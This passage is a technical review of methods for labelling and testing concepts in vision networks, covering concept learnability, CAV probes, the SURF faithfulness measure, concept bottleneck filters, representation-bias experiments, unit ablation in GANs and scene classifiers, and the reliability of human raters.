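These results seem at first to contradict the worry that easy concepts crowd out hard ones, because Ramaswamy and colleagues found hard concepts where we would expect easy ones if the worry were right.

The 50 concepts in IBD's ten explanations have a median score of about 16%, roughly twice the 7.6% for Broden's concepts overall. IBD therefore seems to have favoured the more learnable concepts, even though most of the ones it chose were harder to learn than the classes. The comparison is rough because it covers only ten classes and IBD considers only some of Broden's categories.

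Ramaswamy and colleagues also suggest that explanation methods pick out hard concepts partly because these occur together with the class, whether or not the network uses them. For example, their simplest method predicts the network's output directly from the annotators' labels. "Screen door" can therefore get a large weight for "bathroom" just because annotators often marked screen doors in pictures that the network called bathrooms, even if the network has no information about screen doors.

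The study also makes it possible to check, at least roughly, whether learnability predicts which concepts become unit labels. Its appendix lists 123 units of the scene network that passed the Network Dissection cut-off on two image collections, though the two often gave different labels. Twelve of the 49 distinct concepts in the ten explanations appear among the labels from ADE20K. Some examples:

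| Concept | Normalised AP | Units with this label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field | 6.8% | 4 |
| Painting | 10.5% | 1 |
| Bathtub | 11.1% | 2 |
| Toilet | 39.9% | 2 |
| Cow | 63.7% | 0 |
| Tennis court | 74.0% | 0 |

The 24 most learnable concepts account for six of the twelve, and the 25 least learnable for the other six. None of the six concepts with a score above 50% labels a unit on the list, while "field" labels four. The painting unit has an IoU of 0.119, well above the cut-off, although paintings are hard to learn by this measure.

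In this small sample, learnability doesn't predict unit labels. Fields show why this might happen. They cover large areas, which makes them easy to match, but a trained probe may struggle to tell pictures of them from pictures of other grassy or bare ground. The sample is not random, however, because IBD selected the concepts and the list leaves out units that passed the cut-off on only one collection.

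### CAVs trained without the concept

High learnability doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. "Shanties" has one of the highest scores in the study, but it is an odd explanation for an indoor store. A trained probe can also predict a concept accurately by recognising something that usually appears with it.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, examined this problem for 148 of Broden's object concepts, selected because they appear in at least 150 pictures and cover at least 1% of the picture area. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier on activations from a late layer of a ResNet50, using 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without. Giving every concept the same number of examples avoids one of the problems with the earlier study.

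They then trained a second classifier without any examples of the concept. For cars, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train the standard classifier to separate pictures with cars from pictures without.
2. Run it on further pictures without cars until it has mistaken 50 of them for pictures with cars.
3. Train a new classifier to separate these 50 false positives from ordinary pictures without cars.
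4. Test both classifiers on the same held-out pictures, half of which contain cars.

Averaged over the 148 concepts, the standard classifiers were right 81% of the time and the new ones 74%, where chance is 50%. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. For comparison, the standard CAVs for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

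Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that CAVs depend heavily on spuriously correlated features, which help to predict a concept but aren't necessary for it. The false positives partly support this. False positives for "car" often showed roads and buildings, and those for "building" suggested that the classifier relied on the sky.

But the experiment would give similar results even for some CAVs that had no such problem. The second classifier was trained on pictures without cars, but its labels came from the first classifier, which had been trained on pictures with cars. The false positives are pictures whose activations happen to lie far along the first CAV. If the activations of pictures without cars varied equally in all directions, the average difference between the false positives and the other pictures would lie along the first CAV. The second classifier would then tend to recover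 that CAV even if it represented only cars.

Some false positives also share features with the concept that are hardly spurious. For "dog", Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that features of living animals were important. A cat has fur, eyes and four legs like a dog, so a classifier trained on cats would learn something about dogs. The 74% therefore shows that accuracy is a poor test of whether a CAV represents its concept, but it doesn't measure how much of a standard CAV is spurious.

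Other results from the same study help to explain the bathroom example. The CAVs for "countertop" and "toilet" had a cosine similarity of 0.54, and those for "countertop" and "screen door" 0.48. These three concepts look different but often occur in the same room. A probe trained on "screen door" may therefore partly learn to recognise bathrooms. If so, its CAV would help to predict "bathroom" for the circular reason that it already represents bathrooms. These similarities come from a different network, so they are only suggestive.

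### Testing whether a CAV represents its concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measurement to supplement accuracy. One is hard accuracy, which is accuracy on test pictures whose backgrounds they have replaced with random pictures that don't contain the concept. A classifier that recognises horses by the pasture behind them should do badly on this test.

The segmentation score measures where in the picture a linear classifier's evidence comes from. The classifier adds up a contribution from every position on the activation map, and the score is the share of the positive contributions that falls within the concept's mask.

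Augmentation robustness measures how much the CAV responds to changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the picture or removing its colour. If v is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and Δz is the resulting change in activations, then

robustness = 1 − average of |v · Δz| ÷ ‖Δz‖

They compared several ways of finding a concept activation vector (CAV). One takes the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Another trains the CAV to reproduce the concept's mask, and a third averages that CAV with the standard one. They also tried versions that use the same weights at every position, so that a wheel counts equally wherever it appears.

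| Type of CAV | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Standard classifier, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 |
| Trained on masks | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Trained on masks, same weights everywhere | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |
| Mixed, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 |

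Hard accuracy gives better evidence of spurious correlations than the false positives do. The standard classifier's accuracy falls from 83% to 55%, close to chance. The edited pictures' artificial look may cause some of this drop, but the CAVs trained on masks lose much less accuracy, so the editing alone is unlikely to explain it.

The CAVs rank quite differently by ordinary accuracy than by hard accuracy. Those trained on masks have the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest hard accuracy. Using the same weights everywhere improves both measures for every type of CAV tested. The mixed CAV is a reasonable compromise because it matches the best ordinary accuracy, and its hard accuracy is only about two points below that of the best CAV trained on masks. More training pictures improved the standard classifiers and those trained on masks but hardly improved the difference of averages.

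The segmentation and robustness scores both have weaknesses that matter for comparing concepts. If a classifier's positive contributions are spread evenly over the picture, its segmentation score equals the concept's share of the area. This gives "sky" an advantage over "lamp", which is another form of matching ease. Almost any direction looks robust when there are many dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, a random CAV has an expected robustness of about 0.99, as high as most of the reported values. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues similarly point out that low similarity between CAVs doesn't show that the CAVs represent their concepts.

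Even an imperfect CAV can contain information about its concept. When they moved activations along the CAV for "dog", the network's scores for dog breeds rose in about 70% of cases, compared with close to 50% for most unrelated classes. All the types of CAV gave this result. In some late layers, the effect for dog breeds disappeared. They suspect that the CAVs there represented the concept poorly, since accuracy tends to rise towards later layers.

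### Whether concepts account for the network's output

A CAV could represent its concept perfectly without affecting the network's decisions. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the network's computation. One way to test this is to estimate the network's output from the explanation alone and compare the estimate with the actual output. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) developed such a test for methods that discover concepts without annotations.

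These methods find several CAVs for each class and give each one an importance. Kumar and Ahuja's measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), calculates the score for class i as

score for class i = Σ importance of concept k for class i × amount of concept k in the picture

It then compares these scores with the network's own, using both the average error across all classes and the share of the total probability that the explanation assigns to the wrong classes. SURF has no parameters to train.

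Kumar and Ahuja first tested the measures. They built a perfect explanation from the weights of the network's last layer, then made the importances random, and then made the CAVs random too. A good measure should give the perfect explanation an error of zero and the random ones much larger errors. SURF put 0%, 86% and 88% of the probability in the wrong place for the three explanations. An older measure did not take the importances into account, so it still gave a perfect score when they were random.

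Another older measure uses a small network, with about a million parameters, trained to reconstruct the output from the concepts. In one version, this network agreed with the original network's top choice on 9% of pictures for the perfect explanation and 98% for the completely random one. The added network can learn the task itself, just as Hewitt and Liang's more flexible trained probes can.

When Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven existing methods, none was very faithful. On an object classifier, the best method, which used a sparse autoencoder, misplaced 19.5% of the probability. A method called ICE matched the classifier's top choice on 98.9% of pictures but misplaced 63% of the probability, so checking only the top choice would have made its explanation look almost perfect.

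These results don't show whether annotated concepts such as "toilet" are faithful, and SURF works only at the last layer. But a similar test could help judge the advice to drop hard concepts. If an explanation reproduces the network's scores for "bathroom" equally well without "screen door", that concept adds nothing to the explanation's predictions. If the error rises without it, the concept contributes information that the others lack, even though it is hard to learn. That information might come from the room rather than the screen door.

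Kumar and Ahuja avoid another common test, in which researchers delete a concept and measure how much the network's output changes. It is unclear how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and setting its activation to zero may not achieve this. Deletion can also create activations that no real picture would produce, and the network may respond to those unpredictably.

### Dropping poorly learned concepts

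Concept bottleneck models build concepts into the network, which avoids the question of whether the network uses them. One layer contains a neuron for each concept, and the model calculates its final answer from these neurons. Poor learnability has a more direct effect here, because if a neuron labelled "toilet" can't detect toilets, every explanation that mentions it is misleading.

Oikarinen and colleagues remove such neurons automatically. They ask the language model GPT-3 for concepts that might help recognise each class, and discard those that are too long, too similar to a class name or to another concept, or apparently absent from the training pictures. They use CLIP, a model that rates how well a phrase fits a picture, instead of human annotations. They train each concept neuron on an existing network's features to match CLIP's ratings, then discard it if its similarity to those ratings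 on validation pictures is below 0.45.

To calculate the match, they rescale the neuron's activations and CLIP's ratings to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cube both, and take the cosine similarity. Like Network Dissection's threshold, cubing makes the score depend mostly on agreement on the few pictures with the strongest responses. A picture where both values are 3 contributes 729 times as much as one where both are 1.

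This filter requires a minimum level of learnability, which is easier to defend than requiring every concept to be easier than its class. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the 0.45 threshold by hand as a sign that a neuron was interpretable. The resulting models remained fairly accurate, reaching 72.0% on ImageNet, compared with 74.4% for a standard network with a similarly sparse final layer. On CUB, the figures were 74.3% and 76.0%.

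However, good accuracy doesn't show that the remaining neurons represent their concepts. If CLIP rates any picture of a bathroom highly for "toilet", a neuron can pass the filter by recognising bathrooms. The filter removes concepts that the neuron fails to learn from CLIP, but not those for which CLIP itself relies on a correlation.

Checking only whether a concept occurs in the data is an even weaker test of learnability. For a set of chest X-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discards a concept if a medical version of CLIP scores its similarity to every training image below 0.2. This removes concepts that probably never occur, but a concept can occur often and still be hard to learn.

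Neither filter tests Ramaswamy and colleagues' recommendation, because neither compares a concept's learnability with that of the class. A researcher could test the recommendation directly by building two explanations of equal length for the same network, one limited to concepts that are easier to learn than the class and one without that limit. The researcher would then compare how well each explanation predicts the network's output on new pictures, and whether changing the concepts it names changes that output. For art galleries, this would show whether binders explain the network's output better than paintings do.

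## Experiments that set a feature's difficulty or remove units

Real concepts that are hard to learn may also be small, rare or of little use to the network, so comparing real concepts can't isolate the effect of difficulty. Researchers can set difficulty and usefulness separately in features they invent. Removing units from a trained network instead tests whether the network relies on the labeled units.

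### When features compete

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures of single objects with ten possible shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one of these features, then trained probes on the upper layers to see which features could be decoded.

A probe could predict colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Shape was harder to predict, and texture was hardest. Training a network on one feature made that feature easier to predict, unless probes already predicted it perfectly. It also made the other features harder to predict, though probes still did better than chance.

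The experimenters then paired the features so that, for example, every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange. Either feature alone was enough to get every label right. The networks mostly learned the feature that probes could read more easily from the untrained networks, which was colour over shape and shape over texture. In AlexNet, the other feature was sometimes harder to read out after training than before. A network may therefore discard much of the information about a concept that is visible in every picture and useful for the task, in which case the lack of a unit label for that concept would be accurate.

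A network can rely more on an easy feature than on a hard one even when the easy feature predicts the label less accurately. In another experiment, each input was a list of 32 binary numbers. Half of the numbers carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which requires the XOR operation (true if exactly one of two conditions holds). The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples, but the network already relied more on the easy feature when that one matched in only 80%. The network was trained on just 256 examples, which may have made it particularly unlikely to use the hard feature.

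### Equally useful and equally well learned

In these experiments the easy feature may be stronger simply because the network uses it more. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. A small network with four hidden layers received binary inputs and had to report two features:

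easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The hard feature was 1 if an odd number of its four inputs were 1. The two features were statistically independent, each was present in half of the examples, and each determined exactly one output. After training, the network computed both features without error on new examples.

To measure how strongly the last hidden layer represented a feature, the experimenters fitted a linear regression that predicts every unit's activation from the value of the feature. The variance explained is

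R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) ÷ (total variance of the activations)

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) returns to this experiment and reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

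Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but still favored the easy feature. Another part comes from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. A network can compute XOR as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and the intermediate steps produce different activations. A regression on the final answer misses the activity from those steps, so Lampinen and colleagues gave each possible pattern of the hard feature's inputs its own variable in the regression. A large gap remained when the network learned both features together, but when it learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared and sometimes reversed slightly.

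Unit labels may have a similar problem. A probe dataset has masks for wheels, but usually none for the intermediate patterns a network might use to detect them. A unit that responds to such a pattern would get either no label or the label of a concept that overlaps with it.

Frequency also mattered. In a version with two easy and two hard features, one of each kind was present in 50% of examples and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance, although the network's outputs were again perfect for all four. Part of this difference would arise even if the network represented rare and common features with equally large shifts in its activations. A feature that is present in a share p of examples and shifts the activations by a fixed amount produces variance proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones. A rare feature would then explain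 only 36% as much variance as a common one. The experiment therefore mixes frequency's effect on learning with its effect on the measurement, as unit labels do.

Networks don't always represent easy features more strongly, so a concept's ease isn't enough to predict how strongly a given network will represent it. With moderate dropout and Adam, a common training algorithm, the fully trained network represented the hard feature slightly more strongly. The vision experiments are a more serious exception. Networks learned to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, using a separate output for each. Ordinary CNNs represented colour most strongly in their final pooling layer, but ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though both learned colour fastest and shape slowest. When the pictures contained three objects and each feature had only two possible labels, ResNets, too,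 represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

### From variance to labels

The advantage of the easy feature also appears in single units. Lampinen and colleagues examined the 64 units in the last hidden layer of one network. The units that ended up with the strongest signal about the hard feature had started with the strongest signal about the easy one, and most units continued to vary more with the easy feature. A researcher who named each unit after the feature that explains most of its variance would name nearly all of them after the easy feature and might name none after the hard one.

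Network Dissection labels a unit by its highest activations, which can give a different label than the variance each feature explains. Suppose a unit's activation is the sum of 3 if the easy feature is present and 1 if the hard feature is present. If the features are independent and each is present half the time, the easy feature explains 90% of the variance, but the unit reaches its highest activation, 4, only when both features are present.

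| Share of activations that count as active | IoU with the easy feature | IoU with the hard feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top half | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Top quarter | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The top quarter contains only examples with both features, so the unit matches both features equally well. At the looser threshold, the unit is a perfect detector for the easy feature. A strict threshold may therefore give hard concepts better match scores than the variance figures would lead one to expect. This fits the earlier observation that broad, common concepts such as "brown" come to dominate the labels as the threshold loosens. But the strict threshold also hides that this unit mostly follows the easy feature.

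### Simple and complex features in an ImageNet network

The same question arises for networks trained on photographs, but researchers don't set the difficulty of those networks' features. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured it after training in a ResNet50 that classifies 78.9% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly. They used an algorithm to find 10,000 directions in the activation space of the second-to-last layer, about five times as many as the layer has channels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as anything that computes a single number from the input, which includes these directions. The results are only indirect evidence about single channels.

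The complexity of a feature depends on how early in the network a linear trained probe can read it. If I(ℓ) is the information about the feature that such a probe extracts from layer ℓ, and the network has n layers, then

complexity = 1 − (I(1) + I(2) + … + I(n)) ÷ n

A feature scores low if probes can already decode it in the first layers, and high if they can decode it only in the last layers. The measure assumes that each layer arranges information so that a linear probe can use it. Where this is false, the measure overestimates the feature's complexity.

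The simplest features included sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Many features related to people were of medium complexity, although ImageNet has no class for people. Ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers were among the most complex.

The network also processes simple and complex features differently. Each block of a ResNet adds the result of its own computation to a copy of its input. From about the third block onwards, the copy contains nearly all the information about the simplest features, so later blocks pass them on with little change. The network builds complex features gradually, using both the copies and the new computations. Complex features also tend to appear later in training, with a correlation of about 0.5 between complexity and how long it takes before a probe can read the feature.

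Fel and colleagues measured a feature's importance by the average size of its contribution to a class score. By the end of training, complex features were generally less important than simple ones. Averaging may undervalue specialised features, such as one for whiskers, which could be decisive for a few kinds of animal but irrelevant to most other pictures.

After the first pass through the training data, importance and complexity showed no such relation. During training, the most important 1% of features became less complex, while the average complexity rose and then levelled off. Fel and colleagues interpret this as the network learning shorter ways to compute the features it relies on most. If they are right, importance can make a feature easy, as well as the other way round. This is a good reason to measure a concept's learnability on a different network, since a probe trained on the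 network under study may learn a concept easily because that network relies on it.

### Adjusting away a real effect

Sky is easier than whiskers for a unit to match and simpler for a network to compute. If more units have the label "sky" than "whiskers", the cause could be the scoring rule, the network's learning, or both.

Researchers can overcorrect for ease if they predict each concept's number of units from it and interpret only the residual. In the following invented example, a regression across all concepts predicts each concept's number of units from its area, frequency and learnability.

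| | Sky | Whiskers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units with this label in the trained network | 24 | 4 |
| Units with this label in an untrained network | 6 | 0 |
| Units that the regression predicts from ease | 23 | 4 |
| Left over after subtracting the prediction | 1 | 0 |
| Left over after subtracting the untrained network | 18 | 4 |

Training may have given the network 18 additional sky units because sky is easy to learn. These units would be real, but the regression subtracts them together with the artefact, so sky looks unremarkable. Subtracting the untrained network's count leaves them in, because learning can't affect that count. However, if ten more units respond to whiskers but miss the cut-off because whiskers are so thin, neither subtraction recovers them.

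The right adjustment depends on the researcher's question. Holding area, frequency and shape constant makes sense when testing whether a label merely reflects how easy the concept is to match. A researcher who wants to list what the network represents should leave in any advantage that comes from learning.

Neither list shows how much the network uses each concept. In the experiment with independent outputs, the two features had equal roles, but one explained about ten times as much variance as the other, so an accurate description of what drives the activations would have been misleading about what the network computes. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) question whether "bias" is the right word for this, since the difference in representation is real and has consequences, but they keep it mainly because common analysis methods lead researchers to biased conclusions. They warn of a "streetlight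 effect", in which a whole field studies the features with the strongest signals and overlooks others that matter to the system's behaviour.

Changing the activations gives better evidence that a network uses a feature. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference between activations with and without a feature, then added multiples of it to the activations or subtracted them. They could reverse the network's answer about either feature for every example without changing its answer about the other, as long as the change to the activations wasn't extreme. The hard feature needed a smaller change, so the network depended on it despite its weak signal.

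### Removing units from an image generator

A GAN's units act before the picture exists, so a researcher can change them and see whether an object appears or disappears. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues defined the average causal effect of a set of units on trees as

effect = average tree area with the units forced on − average tree area with them forced off

Trying every set of 20 units out of 512 would take far too long, so they gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights to increase the effect, with a penalty for large weights. The 20 units with the highest final weights formed the causal set.

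They compared this ranking with one based on IoU by removing more and more units from a GAN that generates pictures of churches. The causal ranking removed trees more effectively, partly because the search selected units for their effect on trees. The two rankings are also related, because the search started from weights proportional to IoU.

IoU alone is still a useful guide to what the units do. In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees from a church GAN and measured 10,000 generated pictures. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, while the buildings remained, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. These units therefore help to produce trees as a group, but the role of any single unit is less clear because a few of the 20 may account for most of the drop. Other units can produce trees too, since 46.7% of the tree pixels remained.

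The same segmentation network produced the tree masks for the IoU and counted the tree pixels afterwards. If it mislabeled hedges as trees, for example, units that generate hedges could pass both tests.

In a GAN that generates conference rooms, removing 20 units erased most people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that the GAN has learned to treat chairs as a necessary part of a conference room. A simpler possibility is that more units produce chairs. In a living-room GAN, 65 of the 512 units in one layer matched sofas, so removing 20 of them would leave 45.

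Bau and colleagues removed 20 units that produced visible flaws in generated images. A standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones fell from 43.16 to 27.14, where lower is better. Removing 20 random units as a control left it at 43.17. This kind of control would also be useful for labels. For a tree label, a stricter version would remove 20 units labelled with other concepts of similar area and frequency and check how many tree pixels disappear.

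### Removing units from a scene classifier

A classifier outputs only class scores, which don't show directly whether it has lost a concept such as snow. Bau and colleagues therefore tested how well a VGG-16 could tell one scene class from all the others after they set units in its last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining. They ranked units by their individual effects on training pictures and measured accuracy on held-out pictures.

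| Units in the layer | Accuracy for "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy across all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units had labels related to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across classes, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

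These results seem to conflict with earlier work. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) recounts a finding that removing units selective for one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other units did. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2019), Chen, Ding and colleagues also conclude that such units, which they call interpretable, aren't critical to generalisation.

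However, overall accuracy is a weak test of a specialised unit. Ski resorts make up 1 in 365 of the test pictures, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points. Removing the 20 units lowered it by 0.7 points, so the units also helped the network recognise other classes.

Bau and colleagues also found that units with a high IoU tended to be among the four most important units for many classes, while units that mattered to one class or none had a lower IoU. This could be because the network relies most on units that represent clear concepts, or because some concepts are easier than others. Trees and buildings occur in many kinds of scene, so their units can affect many classes, and they cover enough pixels to allow a high IoU. A wheelchair unit would probably matter to only a few classes, and its IoU would be low because wheelchairs cover few pixels.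 Comparing units whose concepts have similar areas and frequencies would separate the two explanations.

### An effect on a class is not an effect on the concept

Bau and colleagues conclude from the removals that the object detection is not spurious, because each unit is important to particular classes. The experiment shows that the network depends on each unit, but not that it uses the unit to detect the concept in its label. A unit that responds to any bright, white expanse could get the label "snow", and removing it would still make ski resorts harder to recognise.

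A better test of the label would use pictures of snow that doesn't look white and of white things that aren't snow. If the unit detects snow, removing it should reduce accuracy most on pictures where the snow looks blue-grey at dusk, and little on pictures of white beaches. If it detects whiteness, the pattern should be the reverse. A researcher could also train a probe for snow on a later layer and test the same probe after removing the unit. If the probe still predicts snow equally well but the network's accuracy on ski resorts falls, the unit probably contributes something other than snow.

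A small effect from removing a unit is also ambiguous, because other units may compensate. Suppose a network recognises a car whenever either of two wheel units is active, and the two nearly always respond together. Removing one changes almost nothing, but removing both makes the network miss cars. A ranking based on individual removals would put both units near the bottom, even though their labels are correct and the network relies on wheels to recognise cars. Removing units in pairs or larger groups can reveal this, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly.

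Removing many units also produces unnatural activations. Zero is a normal value for a single unit after a ReLU, but setting 492 of a layer's 512 units to zero for every picture gives the later layers input far from anything they received in training. The high accuracy for ski resorts under these conditions is impressive, but a low accuracy would have been hard to interpret.

Any bias in the method used to choose an intervention's targets also carries over to its results. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with some other analysis. If that analysis favours easy features, the intervention can confirm that those features matter without testing the hard ones. A strong intervention on one feature may also obscure the contributions of others, so that one of several mechanisms looks like the only one.

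Their main recommendation is to characterise the system's behaviour as completely as possible and then look for parts that the known features don't explain. For a scene classifier, a researcher could remove every unit that passed the Network Dissection cut-off and record which classes the network still recognises. As a comparison, the researcher could separately remove the same number of unlabelled units with similar average activations. If the network still recognises a class without the labelled units but not without the unlabelled ones, recognising that class depends largely on units that the probe dataset has no good label for.

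## What people can check: fineness of annotation and length of explanation

Network Dissection can only give a unit a label from the probe dataset. If no label has the right breadth, the unit gets one that is too broad or too narrow, or none at all. Researchers can describe the unit more exactly with finer annotations or a formula that combines several concepts, but the description is then harder for people to check.

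### How raters judged Network Dissection's labels

Bau and colleagues had crowd workers check the unit labels for an AlexNet trained on scenes. For each unit, the workers saw 15 pictures with the most active regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. The phrase was either the automatic label or a description that people had written for the same unit in an earlier study.

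| Layer | Units included | Human-written descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The comparison favours the human-written descriptions because Bau and colleagues included a unit only if a first group of raters had accepted its human-written description. The third column shows how often a second group accepted the same descriptions. The automatic labels were not screened in this way. The table also excludes labels for the units they left out, which make up about two fifths of conv1 and a quarter of conv5.

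The gap between the two columns is 45 points at conv1 and 20 at conv5. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of units there well. The low acceptance rate at conv1 may therefore be due more to a lack of suitable words than to any fault in the scoring.

### Labels of the wrong breadth

Network Dissection's labels for two units in conv4 did not match people's descriptions. It labelled one unit "chequered", though people described it as responding to windows, and the other "crosswalk", though people described it as responding to horizontal lines.

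A rater might accept or reject either label, depending on the pictures. The front of an office block has windows and is also chequered, so both words could describe the first unit's top pictures. "Crosswalk" is much narrower than "horizontal lines". A rater will accept "crosswalk" if most of the second unit's top 15 pictures happen to show crosswalks, but reject it if they show blinds and staircases.

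When Bau and colleagues built Broden, they also made some labels broader by dropping distinctions of position such as "left front". A unit that responds only to front legs therefore can't get a label that specifies front legs. When they merged synonyms, though, they avoided 29 overly general words, such as "machine" for a car.

The collections within Broden also divide things into concepts differently. Ramaswamy and colleagues used two of them, ADE20K and Pascal, to label their scene network. Two units matched "plant" on ADE20K, with IoUs of 0.082 and 0.068, and "potted plant" on Pascal, with IoUs of 0.194 and 0.140. Pascal also has a "plant" label, so the finer label scored higher there than the broader one. But the higher scores on Pascal don't prove a better fit, because the two collections have different pictures and the concepts cover different shares of them.

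Many other units got two labels with no obvious connection, such as "chair" on ADE20K and "horse" on Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues count 60 such units out of 123 in their main text and 69 in their appendix. They argue that these units don't simply respond to both concepts, because only 7 of the 69 pass the cut-off for both. But a unit that responds to dogs could easily pass the cut-off only on Pascal, because dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20K's.

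### What the top pictures can't reveal

A rater who sees only the pictures that activate a unit most can't tell whether its label is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives the example of a unit that responds to pets. The unit is active for two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not for pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Label | Share of active pictures that show the concept | Share of the concept's pictures that activate the unit | IoU, counted in pictures |
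| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Raters who look at a unit's top pictures estimate how many of the pictures that activate the unit show a given concept, and this share is the same for "pet" and "animal". People can instead collect new pictures of a concept and count how many activate the unit, but that share is the same for "pet" and "dog". Of the three measures, only the IoU distinguishes "pet" from both "animal" and "dog".

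The same paper uses this to build two tests of any measure of how well a label fits. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the concept's positive annotations. The extra-labels test adds wrong positive annotations at random until the total number of positives has doubled. If the original label was right, either change makes it worse, so a sound measure should give a lower score. The table shows how often the score fell by more than 0.001, averaged over units in vision and language models.

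| Measure | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of active inputs that show the concept | 99% | 0% |
| Share of the concept's inputs that activate the unit | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |

Only five of the 18 measures, including IoU and correlation, passed both tests. Accuracy does badly because most inputs neither activate the unit nor show the concept, and these inputs count as correct regardless of the rest. The results were almost the same when the experimenters replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories.

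So IoU measures breadth better than the raters whom Bau and colleagues used to validate it. But the tests also show that a unit's IoU depends on how thorough the annotators were. A unit that tracks a concept perfectly gets an IoU of 0.5 if they missed half of the concept's occurrences. For weaker matches, missing annotations can leave the unit without a label. If a unit's active region and a concept have equal areas and 10% of each overlaps the other, the IoU is 0.053. With half of the annotations missing at random, it drops to 0.034, below the cut-off. Fewer units will therefore get labels for concepts that annotators often overlook, even if the network represents those concepts just as well.

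### Unsure annotators

The annotators of CUB, the collection of bird photographs, described each bird in 28 respects, such as wing colour and beak shape, and marked each answer "guessing", "probably" or "definitely" to show how sure they were (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023, *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*). These answers yield 311 yes-or-no concepts, of which researchers commonly keep 112. An annotator may have to guess the tail colour because the tail is behind a branch, but the mark doesn't show which colours the annotator was hesitating between.

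Concept-based models usually ignore annotators' certainty marks and treat every annotation as certain. Collins and colleagues simulated people correcting a model's concepts while unsure of the right answer, and found that models trained on definite labels benefited much less from such corrections. Training with uncertain labels helped, unless the labels were too uncertain. They also had people re-annotate CUB, giving a probability for each possible answer.

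Wrong guesses by annotators can make a concept look very hard to learn. Suppose 20% of the birds have yellow wings, a classifier identifies them perfectly, and a random 10% of the annotations are wrong. According to these annotations, the classifier detects only 69% of the yellow-winged birds and wrongly flags 2.7% of the others. If we rescale the concept to be as rare as a single species, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did, its normalised precision is only 11%. Annotation errors may thus explain part of the low learnability scores on CUB. A researcher could test this by measuring learnability again using only the answers marked "definitely".

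### Raters who make mistakes

People who check labels make mistakes too. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to pick out the pictures that showed a concept. About 13% of the individual judgements were wrong, even though the researchers had chosen concepts that should be unambiguous, such as "lizard".

At this error rate, most pictures marked as showing a rare concept would not show it. ImageNet has 50,000 validation pictures, about 50 for each class. A person who searched all of them for one class and made random errors at this rate would correctly mark about 44 pictures and wrongly mark about 6,500. Paying three raters to judge every picture would also cost about $600 per label.

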